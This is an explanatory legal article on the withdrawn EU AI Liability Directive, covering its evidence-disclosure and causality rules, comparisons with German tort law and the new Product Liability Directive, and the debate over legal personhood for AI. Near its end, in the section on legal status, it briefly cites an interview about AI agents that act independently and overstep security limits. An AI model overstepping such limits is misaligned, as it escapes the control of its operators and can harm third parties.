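# Thomas Riehm and the Proposed EU AI Liability Directive

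## What did the Commission propose in 2022, and what became of it?

The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was a proposed European Union law on compensation for damage caused by artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published it on 28 September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so it never took effect. Its two main provisions would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about certain AI systems and required courts to presume part of the causal chain that an injured person normally has to prove. Thomas Riehm, a private-law scholar at the University of Passau in Germany, has written on the broader question of who should pay when an AI system does harm, and on what legal ground.

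Each member state would have had to write the new rules into its own law within two years, because a directive does not bind companies or courts directly.

### Fault, causation and the burden of proof

Most compensation claims between strangers depend on fault. According to the European Commission's impact assessment for the proposal, the victim has to prove the defendant's fault (a negligent or intentional act or omission), damage, and a causal link between the two. Because the victim bears this burden of proof, the claim fails if the evidence on any of these points is insufficient, even if the defendant was careless. A few member states presume fault once the victim has proved the other two. The AILD did not change the rules that allow compensation without fault. Under strict liability, a car's owner may have to pay simply because the car was in an accident, and the Product Liability Directive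 (PLD) makes producers pay for defective products.

AI complicates fault claims because it acts between the person allegedly at fault and the damage. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) identifies the hardest step in recital 3 (one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law) as tracing a harmful output back to an input for which somebody was responsible.

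In an example from the impact assessment, a company runs a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city. One robot fails to recognise a colourful baby stroller in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner, drives into it and injures the baby. The vision software may have misread the image, its supplier may never have issued an update, the cleaning company may never have installed one, the employee supervising the fleet remotely may have missed the problem, or a saboteur may have interfered with the sensors. Each explanation points to a different defendant. An expert with access to the robot's logs might rule out sabotage, but the Commission thought it would probably still be impossible to infer a clear causal link between any specific input and the collision.

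*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains the technical reasons. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and an expert can look for the faulty one. A machine-learning system instead fits a mathematical function with many parameters to a set of examples. Where examples are sparse, the function can return almost anything, and a barely perceptible change in the input can abruptly change the output. Even the system's builders, with access to the code and training data, may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a decision. Fernández Llorca and colleagues assumed a cooperative defendant who hands over documentation, data and logs, and still found causation hard to prove, so access to the files would not be enough by itself.

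The evidence of a real problem consists of a respectable argument and a survey of opinion, with no record of lost lawsuits. The researchers all worked at the Commission's own research centre, and their cases are hypothetical. The Commission conceded in the impact assessment that no court had yet faced the problem, because most of the relevant systems were not on the market, and that it could not quantify the scale. In its public consultation, 167 of 227 respondents agreed that victims could struggle to prove their case against opaque and complex AI. Among businesses, 35 of 85 agreed and 24 disagreed.

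### What the proposal covered

The AILD applied to fault-based claims outside contract, whether the victim was a private person or a company. Heirs could also use it, as could insurers who had paid a victim and taken over the claim, and bodies suing on behalf of several victims. It covered any type of damage, including damage from discrimination, for which national law allows compensation. It did not change criminal liability, the EU's rules on transport liability or the liability exemptions for online platforms. It would have applied only to damage occurring after the deadline for national implementation.

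The Commission changed very little within that wide field. It offered no common definition of fault or damage, and left the calculation of damages, limitation periods and the required degree of certainty to national law. A German judge would have kept applying the German concept of negligence. The proposal also followed minimum harmonisation, which means that member states would have had to meet its rules but could have kept or adopted others that favoured claimants more, such as a full reversal of the burden of proof.

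Recital 15 excluded a large group of cases, those in which an AI system only gives information or advice and a human then decides and acts. The Commission saw no need for special rules there because the victim can trace the damage to the human in the usual way. Its example in the impact assessment was a physician who considers an AI system's suggested diagnosis and then makes the decision. The exclusion is reasonable for a doctor who weighs the suggestion, but less obviously so for an official who approves whatever the system suggests, and the drafters did not explain whether the exclusion covered such an official. They also did not repeat it in the articles themselves, which simply refer to damage caused by an AI system's output.

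The larger omission was strict liability, which the European Parliament had requested in October 2020 for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission considered including it, along with compulsory insurance, but chose to wait. Article 5 would instead have required a review five years after the implementation deadline, or about seven years after the directive entered into force, to examine whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and whether they needed insurance.

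### Article 3: getting hold of the evidence

The AI Act, the EU's regulation on the safety and transparency of AI systems, was still a draft when the Commission proposed the AILD and was adopted in 2024. It requires companies to keep documentation and logs for high-risk AI systems, which face its strictest rules for permitted uses. It gives injured people no right to see those records, but Article 3 of the AILD would have let them seek access through the courts.

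A person could ask a court to order disclosure of the evidence before or after suing, but anyone who had not yet sued first had to ask the company for it and be refused. The order could go to the system's provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market), to another company with a provider's duties, or to the user, meaning the organisation operating the system. If a claimant wanted evidence from a company they were not suing, they first had to make all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

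The applicant also needed enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. The articles set no further standard for plausibility, so national judges would have had to decide how much an applicant must already know about an opaque system before getting access to information about it. A strict judge could have removed most of the right's value by requiring too much.

The proposal limited disclosure to high-risk AI systems. In recital 18, the European Commission justified this on the grounds that only operators of these systems have to keep such detailed records, and that requiring the same of other operators would be disproportionate. Someone injured by any other AI system would have had to rely on whatever disclosure national procedure already offered.

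Even then, the court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, for example the part of a data set needed to show a breach of a particular AI Act requirement. It had to weigh trade secrets and other confidential information, and could restrict who read the documents or attended the hearing. The company had to be able to challenge the order. A claimant could also ask the court to have evidence preserved.

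If the defendant refused to comply with a disclosure order, Article 3(5) required the court to presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care which the missing evidence was supposed to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption with its own evidence. The presumption did not apply when a company refused to answer the victim's initial letter, or when the company that defied the order was not the defendant. The wording also required the order to be made within a claim for damages, so a company that ignored an order obtained before any lawsuit would apparently have escaped the presumption.

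### Article 4: the presumption of causality

Article 4 addressed the difficulty that remains once the files are open. A court would have had to presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, under these conditions:

- The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3(5). The fault had to be a breach of a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
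- It was reasonably likely, given the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

The presumption in Article 4 covered only the causal link between the fault and the output. The claimant still had to prove, with ordinary evidence, that the output led to the damage. The European Commission's *Fragen und Antworten* (2022), a German question-and-answer sheet issued the same day, described the presumption more broadly than Article 4 did, stating that the court could presume the breach had caused the damage.

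Some breaches would not have qualified. If a company failed to register its system with an authority, for example, the breach would be unlikely to have affected what the system did. The Commission contrasted this with breaching a duty to keep a system within a certain area of operation. If the damage happened outside that area, the breach would be reasonably likely to have influenced the output.

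For providers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted. The claimant had to show that the training, validation or testing data fell short of the Act's quality criteria, that the system was not transparent enough, that humans could not effectively oversee it, that its accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity was inadequate, or that the provider had failed to take the necessary corrective action immediately. The court had to take the provider's risk management into account when judging this. For users, the relevant breaches were failing to follow the instructions when operating or monitoring the system, failing to suspend it where appropriate, and feeding it data irrelevant to its purpose. Recital 26 allowed users' breaches of other duties in EU or national law to count as well.

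In July 2024 the Commission's staff adapted the draft to the final AI Act but kept the proposed mechanism. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) replaces "user" with "deployer", requires input data to be sufficiently representative as well as relevant, and adds a separate entry for deployers who fail to monitor the system's operation.

Several exceptions limited the presumption. For a high-risk system, the court could not apply it if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link without it. The Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to document their systems well and disclose evidence. It also let a company that had handed over thousands of pages argue that the claimant no longer needed help. That argument is hard to reconcile with the finding of Fernández Llorca and colleagues that full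 access may not be enough even for an expert.

For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. The claimant did not have to explain the technology to show this difficulty. The presumption applied to private individuals who used an AI system outside their work only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to.

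Any defendant could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the damage had another cause.

### A visitor and an industrial robot

Suppose the directive had become law, and a visitor is touring a factory where a robot arm relies on an AI safety component to detect people and stop the arm. The component counts as a high-risk AI system. Its provider trained it almost entirely on images of workers in reflective vests, and the visitor is wearing a dark coat. The arm fails to stop and breaks the visitor's shoulder.

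The visitor suspects the component but knows nothing about the training data. She writes to the provider, which refuses to share anything. She then goes to court with her medical records, the factory's accident report and a witness who saw the arm keep moving. If the judge finds her claim plausible, the judge might order the provider to disclose its records of who appears in the training images and the component's log for the minutes around the accident. The order would probably not cover the whole source code, and the judge could limit access to the lawyers and a few experts.

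She uses these records to sue the provider. She argues that the data did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria, which is one of the listed breaches, and that those criteria exist partly to prevent this kind of injury. If the provider defies a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court presumes the breach. The judge then considers whether the poor data is reasonably likely to have influenced the component's failure to detect her. This is easy to argue because the data set included hardly anyone in ordinary clothes.

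She still has to prove that the missing stop signal led to her injury. If the component did send the signal and a worn mechanical brake failed to hold the arm, her case against this provider fails despite Article 4. If she can show that the arm would have stopped on a signal, the court presumes that the bad data caused the missed detection, which she could hardly have proved herself.

The provider can contest the presumption. It might retrain the component on a proper data set and show that the component still misses a person standing where she stood, or show that the camera had lost power. It might also argue that she could prove the link without a presumption, using the provider's records and the available experts.

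In a claim against the factory, if the factory had mounted the camera at the wrong height, contrary to the instructions, a court could presume that this mistake caused the missed detection. If the factory's only mistake was to leave a safety gate open, it is doubtful that this influenced the component's output. The claimant would then have to prove causation without the presumption, which should not be very hard for an open gate.

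### The withdrawal

The proposal was on hold for most of its existence. According to the file history in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, legislators suspended work on it until they had adopted the AI Act and resumed after the July 2024 update. Axel Voss, the German member responsible for the file in the Parliament, planned a draft report for June 2025, and a plenary vote was expected in February 2026.

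On 11 February 2025 the Commission published its work programme for the year, including a list of pending proposals it intended to withdraw within six months. The AILD is entry 32 of 37. The *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025) gives the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and adds that the Commission would assess whether to make another proposal or choose another approach. The entry for a regulation on standard-essential patents has identical wording, so the stated reason reveals little about what had gone wrong with the AILD in particular.

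The announcement came just after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have played a part in the decision, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. In May 2025 the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged the committee in charge to propose rejecting it.

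Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, gave a different reason for dropping the directive. She argued that it would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had defended the same text as a way to prevent fragmentation. The two positions are partly compatible because minimum harmonisation would have left each state free to go further than the common rules, but that was equally true when the Commission proposed the directive.

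The Commission formally approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. Its notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, so some accounts date the withdrawal to July and others to October. The notice refers readers back to the February list for the reasons.

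## What has Riehm said about liability for AI and about the directive?

Riehm has held the Chair of German and European Private Law, Civil Procedure and Legal Theory at Passau since 2013. His field covers who owes damages and how a claimant proves it in court, and the proposed AI Liability Directive dealt with both.

Searches in German and English found no article, interview, lecture or parliamentary statement in which Riehm assesses the AILD. He may have done so in a commentary or specialist journal that search engines miss. Without such a text, there is no basis for claiming that he found the disclosure rules too weak or the presumption of causality too generous, preferred existing German tort law, or welcomed the directive's withdrawal.

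### Riehm's work on AI

AI is one of Riehm's interests within a career in general private law and procedure. According to the author note to Grigoleit and Riehm's *Die Kategorien des Schadensersatzes im Leistungsstörungsrecht*, a work on damages for breach of an obligation, he studied law in Munich, took his doctorate in 2006, taught in Paris for the German Academic Exchange Service and completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in 2011. He then held a chair in Marburg before moving to Passau. There he also signs the notice listing the statute books law students may bring to the exam in civil dispute resolution, his specialisation area (*Schwerpunktbereich 3*).

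Riehm had written about autonomous driving by 2014. In 2019 he and Stanislaus Meier published "Künstliche Intelligenz im Zivilrecht" ("Artificial Intelligence in Civil Law"). The chapter fills the first 36 pages of Fischer, Hoppen and Wimmers's *DGRI Jahrbuch 2018*, the yearbook of the German Society for Law and Informatics, in the part on the society's 2018 annual meeting in Munich. The e-book came out in November 2019, almost three years before the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, so the chapter cannot assess it.

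The chapter is behind a paywall, and the scholars who cite it say little about its argument. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, cite it alongside three other works for the point that lawyers still have no common definition of AI. The lack of a definition has practical consequences because special liability rules for AI apply only to what the law defines as AI.

*Rechtstheoretische Konzeptionen von Rechtssubjektivität*, a University of Vienna text on theories of legal personality for AI systems, cites the chapter in two footnotes. One of them also lists Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist who wants the law to give software agents a limited legal capacity. The shared footnote suggests that Teubner and the chapter address the same subject, but it doesn't show whether Riehm and Meier agree with him.

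Riehm also chaired the discussion of a talk by Lennart Lutz on what product liability reform means for the car industry, according to the LMU Munich programme for a conference on the reform. Chairing the discussion is not evidence of what he thinks of the new rules. He did not submit a written statement for the German parliament's hearing of 13 April 2026 on its product liability bill. The five statements in Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues' *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2026) are by Julian Kulaga, Felix Methmann, Gerhard Wagner, Christiane Wendehorst and Martin Schmidt-Kessel.

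### Should an AI system owe damages itself?

When Riehm and Meier published their chapter, German private lawyers were arguing about the e-person, a proposed legal status under which an AI system would hold rights and owe damages. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to give autonomous robots this status in a future directive on robotics. The AILD instead placed every duty on a human being or an organisation, usually the provider or the user of the system.

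Forster and Rieder, who approach the question partly as legal historians, explain why someone might want an e-person. They consider a machine that learns and changes its own rules of behaviour, so that nobody can fully predict what it will do. If it injures someone, the user may not be at fault, because they could not control it. A claim against the producer may fail because causation is hard to prove, especially if the software consists of several components. German courts have also refused to extend existing strict liability, such as that of animal keepers, to new situations, because they treat it as an exception. The victim may therefore have nobody they can sue successfully.

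Contracts pose a different problem, because the German Civil Code has no concept of a declaration made by a machine, and a declaration of intent generally requires human conduct. In high-frequency trading, however, an algorithm decides when to place an order and how large it should be. A court could treat the machine as a messenger, but a messenger passes on somebody else's declaration, and this machine produces its own. The court could also treat it as a representative, but human representatives who exceed their authority may have to compensate the other party personally, and a machine has no assets to do so. If the machine were a legal person, it could be a party to the contract, although Forster and Rieder expect that to raise complicated questions of its own.

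### The case for ordinary liability

Other scholars supply the materials for the following argument against the e-person, and it should not be read as a reconstruction of Riehm's:

1. A judgment for damages is worth only as much as the defendant can pay.
2. An AI system owns nothing, so its money has to come from the companies that build or operate it, or from their insurers.
3. The law can make those companies pay directly, without fault if necessary, and can require them to insure.
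4. An e-person therefore gives the victim nothing that ordinary civil liability could not, and it creates new problems.

Supporters of the e-person largely concede the point about money. In the models that Forster and Rieder describe, the robot's funds come from compulsory insurance or from a liability fund that the producer and the operator pay into. They also give an example from ancient Asia Minor, where landowners whose fields had flooded sued the river and won. The fine came out of the ferry tolls, so the people crossing the river paid it.

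The Commission's example of a cleaning robot that hits a baby stroller illustrates the third step. Under fault-based liability, the parents have to work out who was to blame. If the robot were an e-person, they could avoid this by suing the robot and collecting from its insurance. A law making the cleaning company strictly liable would help them just as much, without making the robot a person. They would sue the company, its insurer would pay, and the company could then argue with its software supplier about who should bear the cost.

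Roman lawyers reached a similar solution for animals. Classical Roman law gave the victim a claim, the *actio de pauperie*, against the animal's owner. Greek cities had put animals on trial, and a law on Salamis ordered that a pig which ravaged crops should have its teeth broken. Forster and Rieder regard the Roman claim as effective protection for victims, and it did not depend on any theory of the animal's mind.

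Forster and Rieder report two objections to the e-person from Martin Ebers, a specialist in AI law. The first is that one cannot always locate "the AI" that caused the damage, and a public register of machines would not easily fix this. The second is that a liability fund does not reliably protect victims against insolvency. Also, if a company pays a fixed contribution and the robot's liability ends with the fund, the company gains little by making the robot safer. Supporters could propose contributions that rise with the accident record, but the system would then look much like liability insurance for the company.

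A philosophical objection is that machines cannot be responsible for anything. Nida-Rümelin, in *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, argues that responsibility requires some ability to reason and to act freely and independently, and he does not expect even sophisticated AI systems to acquire that ability any time soon. He rejects blaming the machine even though he grants that it may be impossible to establish which human made the mistake. This is a good reason not to blame a robot morally, but a weaker reason not to make it pay damages. The law already makes companies pay damages although they have no minds, so the argument about money does not depend on settling what AI systems are.

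### The reply from defenders of legal status

Teubner avoids the philosophical objection by basing a software agent's legal capacity on its role in social dealings, above all commercial ones, and on whether it makes decisions under uncertainty. By this he means choices between alternatives that nobody can predict beforehand or correct afterwards. In his view, the agent does not need intelligence, feelings or self-awareness, so an online trading agent could qualify without anyone supposing that it is conscious.

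The proposal is also narrower than the word "person" suggests. German lawyers use the term *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, for an entity that has only the rights and duties it needs for a particular purpose. Gruber (2015), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects*, points out that legal capacity developed through intermediate stages and argues that new kinds of partial legal subject can emerge as technology changes. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, examines the German concept using a theory of legal personhood as a bundle of separate elements. If those elements can be granted separately, a robot could conclude contracts without being able to marry or inherit.

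Full legal capacity would raise questions like these, which is one reason Forster and Rieder reject it. They also reject giving robots only the capacity to conclude contracts. Roman law could separate this from the general capacity to hold rights, but under the German Civil Code only those who can hold rights can conclude contracts. They think a special status with limited rights would fit more easily into the Code, as a third category alongside human beings and legal persons such as companies.

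The obvious alternative to this third category is a company. Wendehorst (2020), in *KI und Rechtsnormen der Haftbarkeit*, accepts that people have given up some control over software that learns from data, and asks whether the legal order needs a fundamental rethink. Forster and Rieder credit her with the idea of an "E-GmbH", a limited company set up to be liable for a robot's damage and backed by a liability fund. It would need no new theory of personhood. Forster and Rieder consider it an artificial detour that adds problems of company law, which seems a little harsh, since lawyers already know how to deal with a company that owes money.

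The case for giving AI systems legal status is stronger for contracts than for accidents. Making an operator pay for an injury settles the victim's claim, but operator liability doesn't determine whether a contract exists when two trading agents agree on a price that neither owner foresaw, or whose knowledge counts if one side made a mistake. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner consider whether such contracts are invalid and whether algorithms are mere tools, and propose treating electronic agents as representatives with partial legal capacity. They then look for equivalents to a human representative's authority and to the states of mind that often matter in contract law. Because such an agent acts for somebody else, its legal status would be much more limited than that of a robot that owes damages out of its own fund.

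On accidents, defenders of the e-person can still point out that the third step of the argument describes only what a legislature could do. Europe has not generally made operators of AI systems strictly liable, and the AILD would not have done so either, so strict liability generally doesn't yet help a victim when no human was careless. This is a fair criticism of existing law, but it does little to support the e-person, which would need even more legislation. A legislature could more easily pass one rule making the operator pay than create a new kind of person, a register and a compulsory fund.

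There may therefore be a case for limited legal status in contract law, but the case in accident law is weak. Even Forster and Rieder, who see technical advantages in a special status, are cautious. They conclude that the e-person would be a paradigm shift that blurs the boundary between humans and machines.

The European Parliament backed away from the idea in 2020, when it stated that current AI systems did not need legal personality and turned to the strict liability of operators instead. The academic debate has continued, and Hawighorst's Tübingen dissertation, *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), examines possible grounds for recognising an "ePerson". In Hauser's interview *Wer haftet für KI-Agenten?* (2026), Benedikt Flöter and Charlotte Petrasch of the law firm YPOG explain why AI agents are not legal subjects under current law, even when they act independently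 and overstep security limits. Anyone harmed by such an agent in Germany therefore has to sue a person or a company.

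## What would the directive have added to existing law?

A claimant who sues over an AI system in Germany usually starts with section 823 of the Civil Code. Under its first paragraph, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or a comparable right owes damages. The second paragraph adds liability for breaching a statute meant to protect the injured person. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), Gerhard Wagner, a private-law scholar in Berlin and a critic of the AILD, says he thinks the AI Act's duties qualify as such protective rules and asks whether anyone needed the AILD.

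### How German courts already ease proof

German courts have eased the claimant's burden of proof, most significantly in a 1968 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice. A farmer's hens had died of fowl pest after being vaccinated with a defective vaccine. Because he could not know what had gone wrong inside the manufacturer's plant, the court made the manufacturer prove that it was not at fault. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, credits this ruling with establishing producer liability in tort as a field. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

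Prima facie evidence (*Anscheinsbeweis*) can help a claimant prove causation. If one car runs into the back of another, a court infers that the driver behind was careless, because such collisions usually result from that driver's carelessness. The driver can defeat the inference by proving facts that make a different course of events a serious possibility, but need not prove that events actually took that course.

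German courts also expect more than a bare denial from a party who knows what happened if the other side cannot know. If that party gives no details, the court treats the allegation as admitted. In its 2020 ruling on Volkswagen's diesel software, the Federal Court of Justice applied this duty to the question of who in the company had known about the software, which a car buyer could not find out. The claimant still bears the burden of proof, however, and has to prove the company's answer wrong once it has given a detailed one.

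Section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure gives a judge discretion to order a party, or sometimes a third party, to produce documents that one of the parties has referred to. The lawsuit must already be under way, and the claimant has to identify the documents and explain what they are relevant to. Judges refuse requests that only search for grounds for a claim. If a party ignores the order, the judge decides what to infer from that.

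### The factory visitor under these rules

If the visitor whose shoulder the robot arm broke sued the provider of the detection component under section 823, the provider would have to disprove its own fault. German law therefore already does part of what Article 3(5) of the AILD would have done. The visitor would have to prove that the component was defective and that it failed to detect her because of the defect.

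An expert may be able to settle both points without seeing any training images, by putting a dummy in a dark coat where she stood and running the arm a hundred times. If the component usually fails to detect this dummy but detects one in a reflective vest, the judge needs little further evidence.

The test works only if the component still runs the same software and fails fairly reliably. If the provider has since updated it, or it fails once in fifty thousand passes, the visitor needs the records, and the existing rules give her little help. Prima facie evidence requires experience of what typically happens, and there is little of it for a new kind of detection software. A dirty lens might explain the accident equally well. The provider would probably have to describe how it trained the component, but it could choose a flattering description. Under section 142, the visitor would have to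 identify files she has never seen.

Article 3 would have let her seek those files before suing. It would also have specified what happens if a defendant defies an order during the lawsuit, a decision that section 142 leaves to the judge.

Article 4 would have changed more. She would have needed to show only that the poor data was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, whether or not such accidents have a typical cause. The provider could not have rebutted the presumption just by raising a serious possibility of another cause, because under German procedure a defendant normally has to prove the opposite to rebut a statutory presumption.

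### The new product liability rules

The visitor will get most of this help anyway through the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026. The German federal government sent parliament a bill on 25 February, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), which replaces an Act from 1989. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that the Bundestag had passed the Act that week. On 1 December, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that the new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, the day of the EU deadline. The Bundestag also had a committee recommendation before it, so the Act may differ in detail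 from the February bill.

The two sets of rules overlap, but they have different limits:

| | AILD as proposed | PLD as in the German bill |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Fault, under national law | A defective product, without fault |
| Who can claim | People and companies | People only |
| Against whom | Anyone at fault, including users of AI | Producers and, in some cases, importers, suppliers and online platforms |
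| For what loss | Any loss that national law compensates | Death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work |
| Disclosure of evidence | High-risk AI systems only, but also before a lawsuit and from companies outside it | All products, but only during a lawsuit and between its parties |
| If the defendant defies the order | The court presumes a breach of duty | The court presumes a defect |

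The proposed AI Liability Directive (AILD) and the Product Liability Directive (PLD) both require a plausible claim before a court orders disclosure. The AILD did not define plausibility, but the German government offers guidance for the PLD, drawn from a competition case. A claimant usually meets the standard by setting out the claim coherently and pointing to concrete indications that make it somewhat likely. The defendant may have to create documents by compiling information it holds. A German judge might well have read Article 3 of the AILD the same way.

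Under Article 10 of the PLD, a court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury, as when a glass bottle bursts. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause such injuries. For complex products, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The German government names machine learning as a technology that courts should take into account here, and it expects claimants to argue that proof is too difficult but not to prove the difficulty.

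The visitor does better under these rules than she would have under the AILD. She doesn't have to address whether the provider was careful. An arm that hits someone standing in front of it is arguably an obvious malfunction, which is one ground for presuming a defect. If the training data fell short of the AI Act, that is a second ground. The PLD's help with causation also extends to the injury, whereas Article 4 of the AILD stopped at the AI system's output and left her to prove that the output caused the injury. She can also sue the robot's manufacturer, because the bill makes the maker of the whole product liable alongside the maker of a defective component.

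Wagner told the Bundestag that the bill contradicts itself, because one section treats a breach of safety law as a defect while another only presumes a defect from the same breach. He traces the contradiction to the directive and expects the EU's Court of Justice to resolve it. Producers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but Wagner knows of no German case in which the existing version of this defence has succeeded.

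A more practical limit is that the bill does not cover older robots. Products that reached the market by 8 December 2026 stay under the 1989 Act unless later software updates amount to a substantial modification. Factories keep robots for a long time, and the AILD would have covered old ones too because it applied based on the date of the damage.

### The claims that product liability leaves out

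For injuries and property damage caused by manufacturers, Wagner concluded that the AILD "will play no role at all". He saw a use for it only for harm the PLD does not cover: damage to business property, violations of personality rights such as honour and privacy, and pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or property damage). According to the Bundesregierung, section 823 will keep its practical importance in the same three areas.

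Business property is the simplest case. If a defective self-driving car crashes into a private car and a delivery van, only the private car's owner can use the PLD. Wagner calls this absurd. He would like Germany to extend its Product Liability Act to business property, but doubts that EU law permits it, because the Court of Justice struck down a similar French rule under the old directive. The AILD would have given the van's owner access to evidence and a presumption of causality, at least for the AI part of the car. In 2022 Wagner wrote that national tort law offers no presumption of fault in such cases either. That is too sweeping for Germany, where the farmer who won in 1968 benefited from a presumption of fault after losing business property.

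On personality rights, Wagner gave the example of speech software that insults members of a group or casts them in a false light. In 2022 no court had decided whether the software's manufacturer would be liable. He thought the AILD "could do some good" in such cases, although the injured person would first have needed a claim under national law.

Another gap concerns chatbots. EU product liability law does not treat information as a product, so according to Wagner a chatbot's maker is not liable under the new Act for grossly wrong medical advice, even if it makes somebody ill. The AILD would probably not have closed this gap, because Recital 15 excluded mere advice and a general chatbot would often not have counted as high-risk.

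The AILD also covered companies and public bodies that use AI, which the PLD generally doesn't reach. Wagner expected this to make little difference, because the AI Act gives users of high-risk systems few duties to breach, and a user who substantially modifies a system becomes liable as its manufacturer under the PLD anyway. He compared the user of an autonomous system to a bus passenger, who has no influence on how the bus is driven.

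The comparison suits someone riding in a driverless car but suits the factory much less, because the factory chose where to install the robot, mounted the camera and decided how close visitors could stand. If the factory mounted the camera at the wrong height, the visitor has no product liability claim against it, and the 1968 ruling on producers doesn't relieve her of proving the factory's fault. Article 4 could at least have helped her prove causation, even for breaches of duties outside the AI Act.

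### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen applications. The system misreads an engineer's foreign degree as no degree, and the employer rejects her. Recruitment systems are high-risk under the AI Act, so she might have obtained the log and the data the employer had entered under Article 3 of the directive. If the employer had used unsuitable data, Article 4 might have let a court presume that the data caused the misreading.

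She would then have had the evidence but very probably no claim. Missing out on a salary is pure economic loss, which section 823(1) does not compensate, and the AILD would not have changed that. Even in a country that compensates such losses, she would have had to prove that she would otherwise have got the job, because the presumption covered causation only up to the system's output. And if a recruiter had considered the system's score before rejecting her, recital 15 might have excluded the case.

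If the system had marked her down because of her sex or ethnic origin, she would have a claim under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act. That Act already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she proves facts that suggest discrimination. Disclosure could still have helped her find those facts.

One way around section 823(1) is to treat the AI Act as a statute that protects people against financial loss. Wagner considers this argument in the case of a bank that refuses a loan. He thinks it hard to deny that the Act protects people from financial harm caused by a bank's AI system, because its drafters repeatedly mentioned credit institutions. The engineer could try a similar argument about recruitment. But Wagner also warns against taking the argument far. Liability for every careless financial harm would have no clear limit, and German courts can refuse to treat a rule as protective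 if the resulting liability would not fit the wider system. Articles 3 and 4 would have been of little use to the engineer unless a court accepted her argument.

### The dispute over the proposal's value

Wagner objected to the overlap and also argued that a claimant's lawyer would have had to combine the AILD, the AI Act and national tort law for a very limited benefit. He called the improvement in the remaining areas "certainly not nothing, but also not much".

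The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of Germany's state justice ministries led by North Rhine-Westphalia, viewed the AILD more favourably. Its *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023) starts from the view that AI mainly makes accidents harder to reconstruct rather than worse, so the law should change the rules of evidence and leave the grounds of liability alone. The group criticised some details but found the AILD's graduated disclosure rules convincing. It was more worried about the PLD, because that directive eases proof for every product, including those simple enough for a claimant to prove a case without help.

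Many lawyers thought the AILD did not go far enough. It would have made fault easier to prove, which does not help a victim when nobody was at fault. The Deutscher Juristentag, a congress of German lawyers, met days before the Commission published the proposal. According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, its civil-law section voted for strict liability of operators whose autonomous systems pose considerable dangers to people and property, modelled on the rule for car keepers. Wagner counts Philipp Hacker and Gerald Spindler among the scholars who wanted strict operator liability, and Andrea Bertolini also favours strict liability in a 2025 study for the European Parliament.

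Wagner replies that strict operator liability would be the worst possible outcome. Making operators pay for accidents will not prevent accidents if the operators cannot make the system safer, whereas the manufacturer can improve the system and charge heavy users more. Many dangerous machines, above all cars, already fall under strict liability. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ also saw no need for a new strict liability rule.

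This answer is persuasive if liability is meant to prevent accidents, which is Wagner's stated premise, but weaker if it is meant to compensate victims. If a system without a defect injures someone and nobody was careless, neither the PLD nor the AILD provides compensation. The operator at least profits from the system and can insure against the risk.

Business groups object to disclosure itself. DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement by the German chambers of commerce, describes the new product liability rules on evidence as contrary to fundamental principles of German civil procedure. The chambers fear fishing expeditions, elaborate record-keeping and the loss of trade secrets. They were commenting on the PLD, but the same complaint could apply to Article 3 of the AILD.

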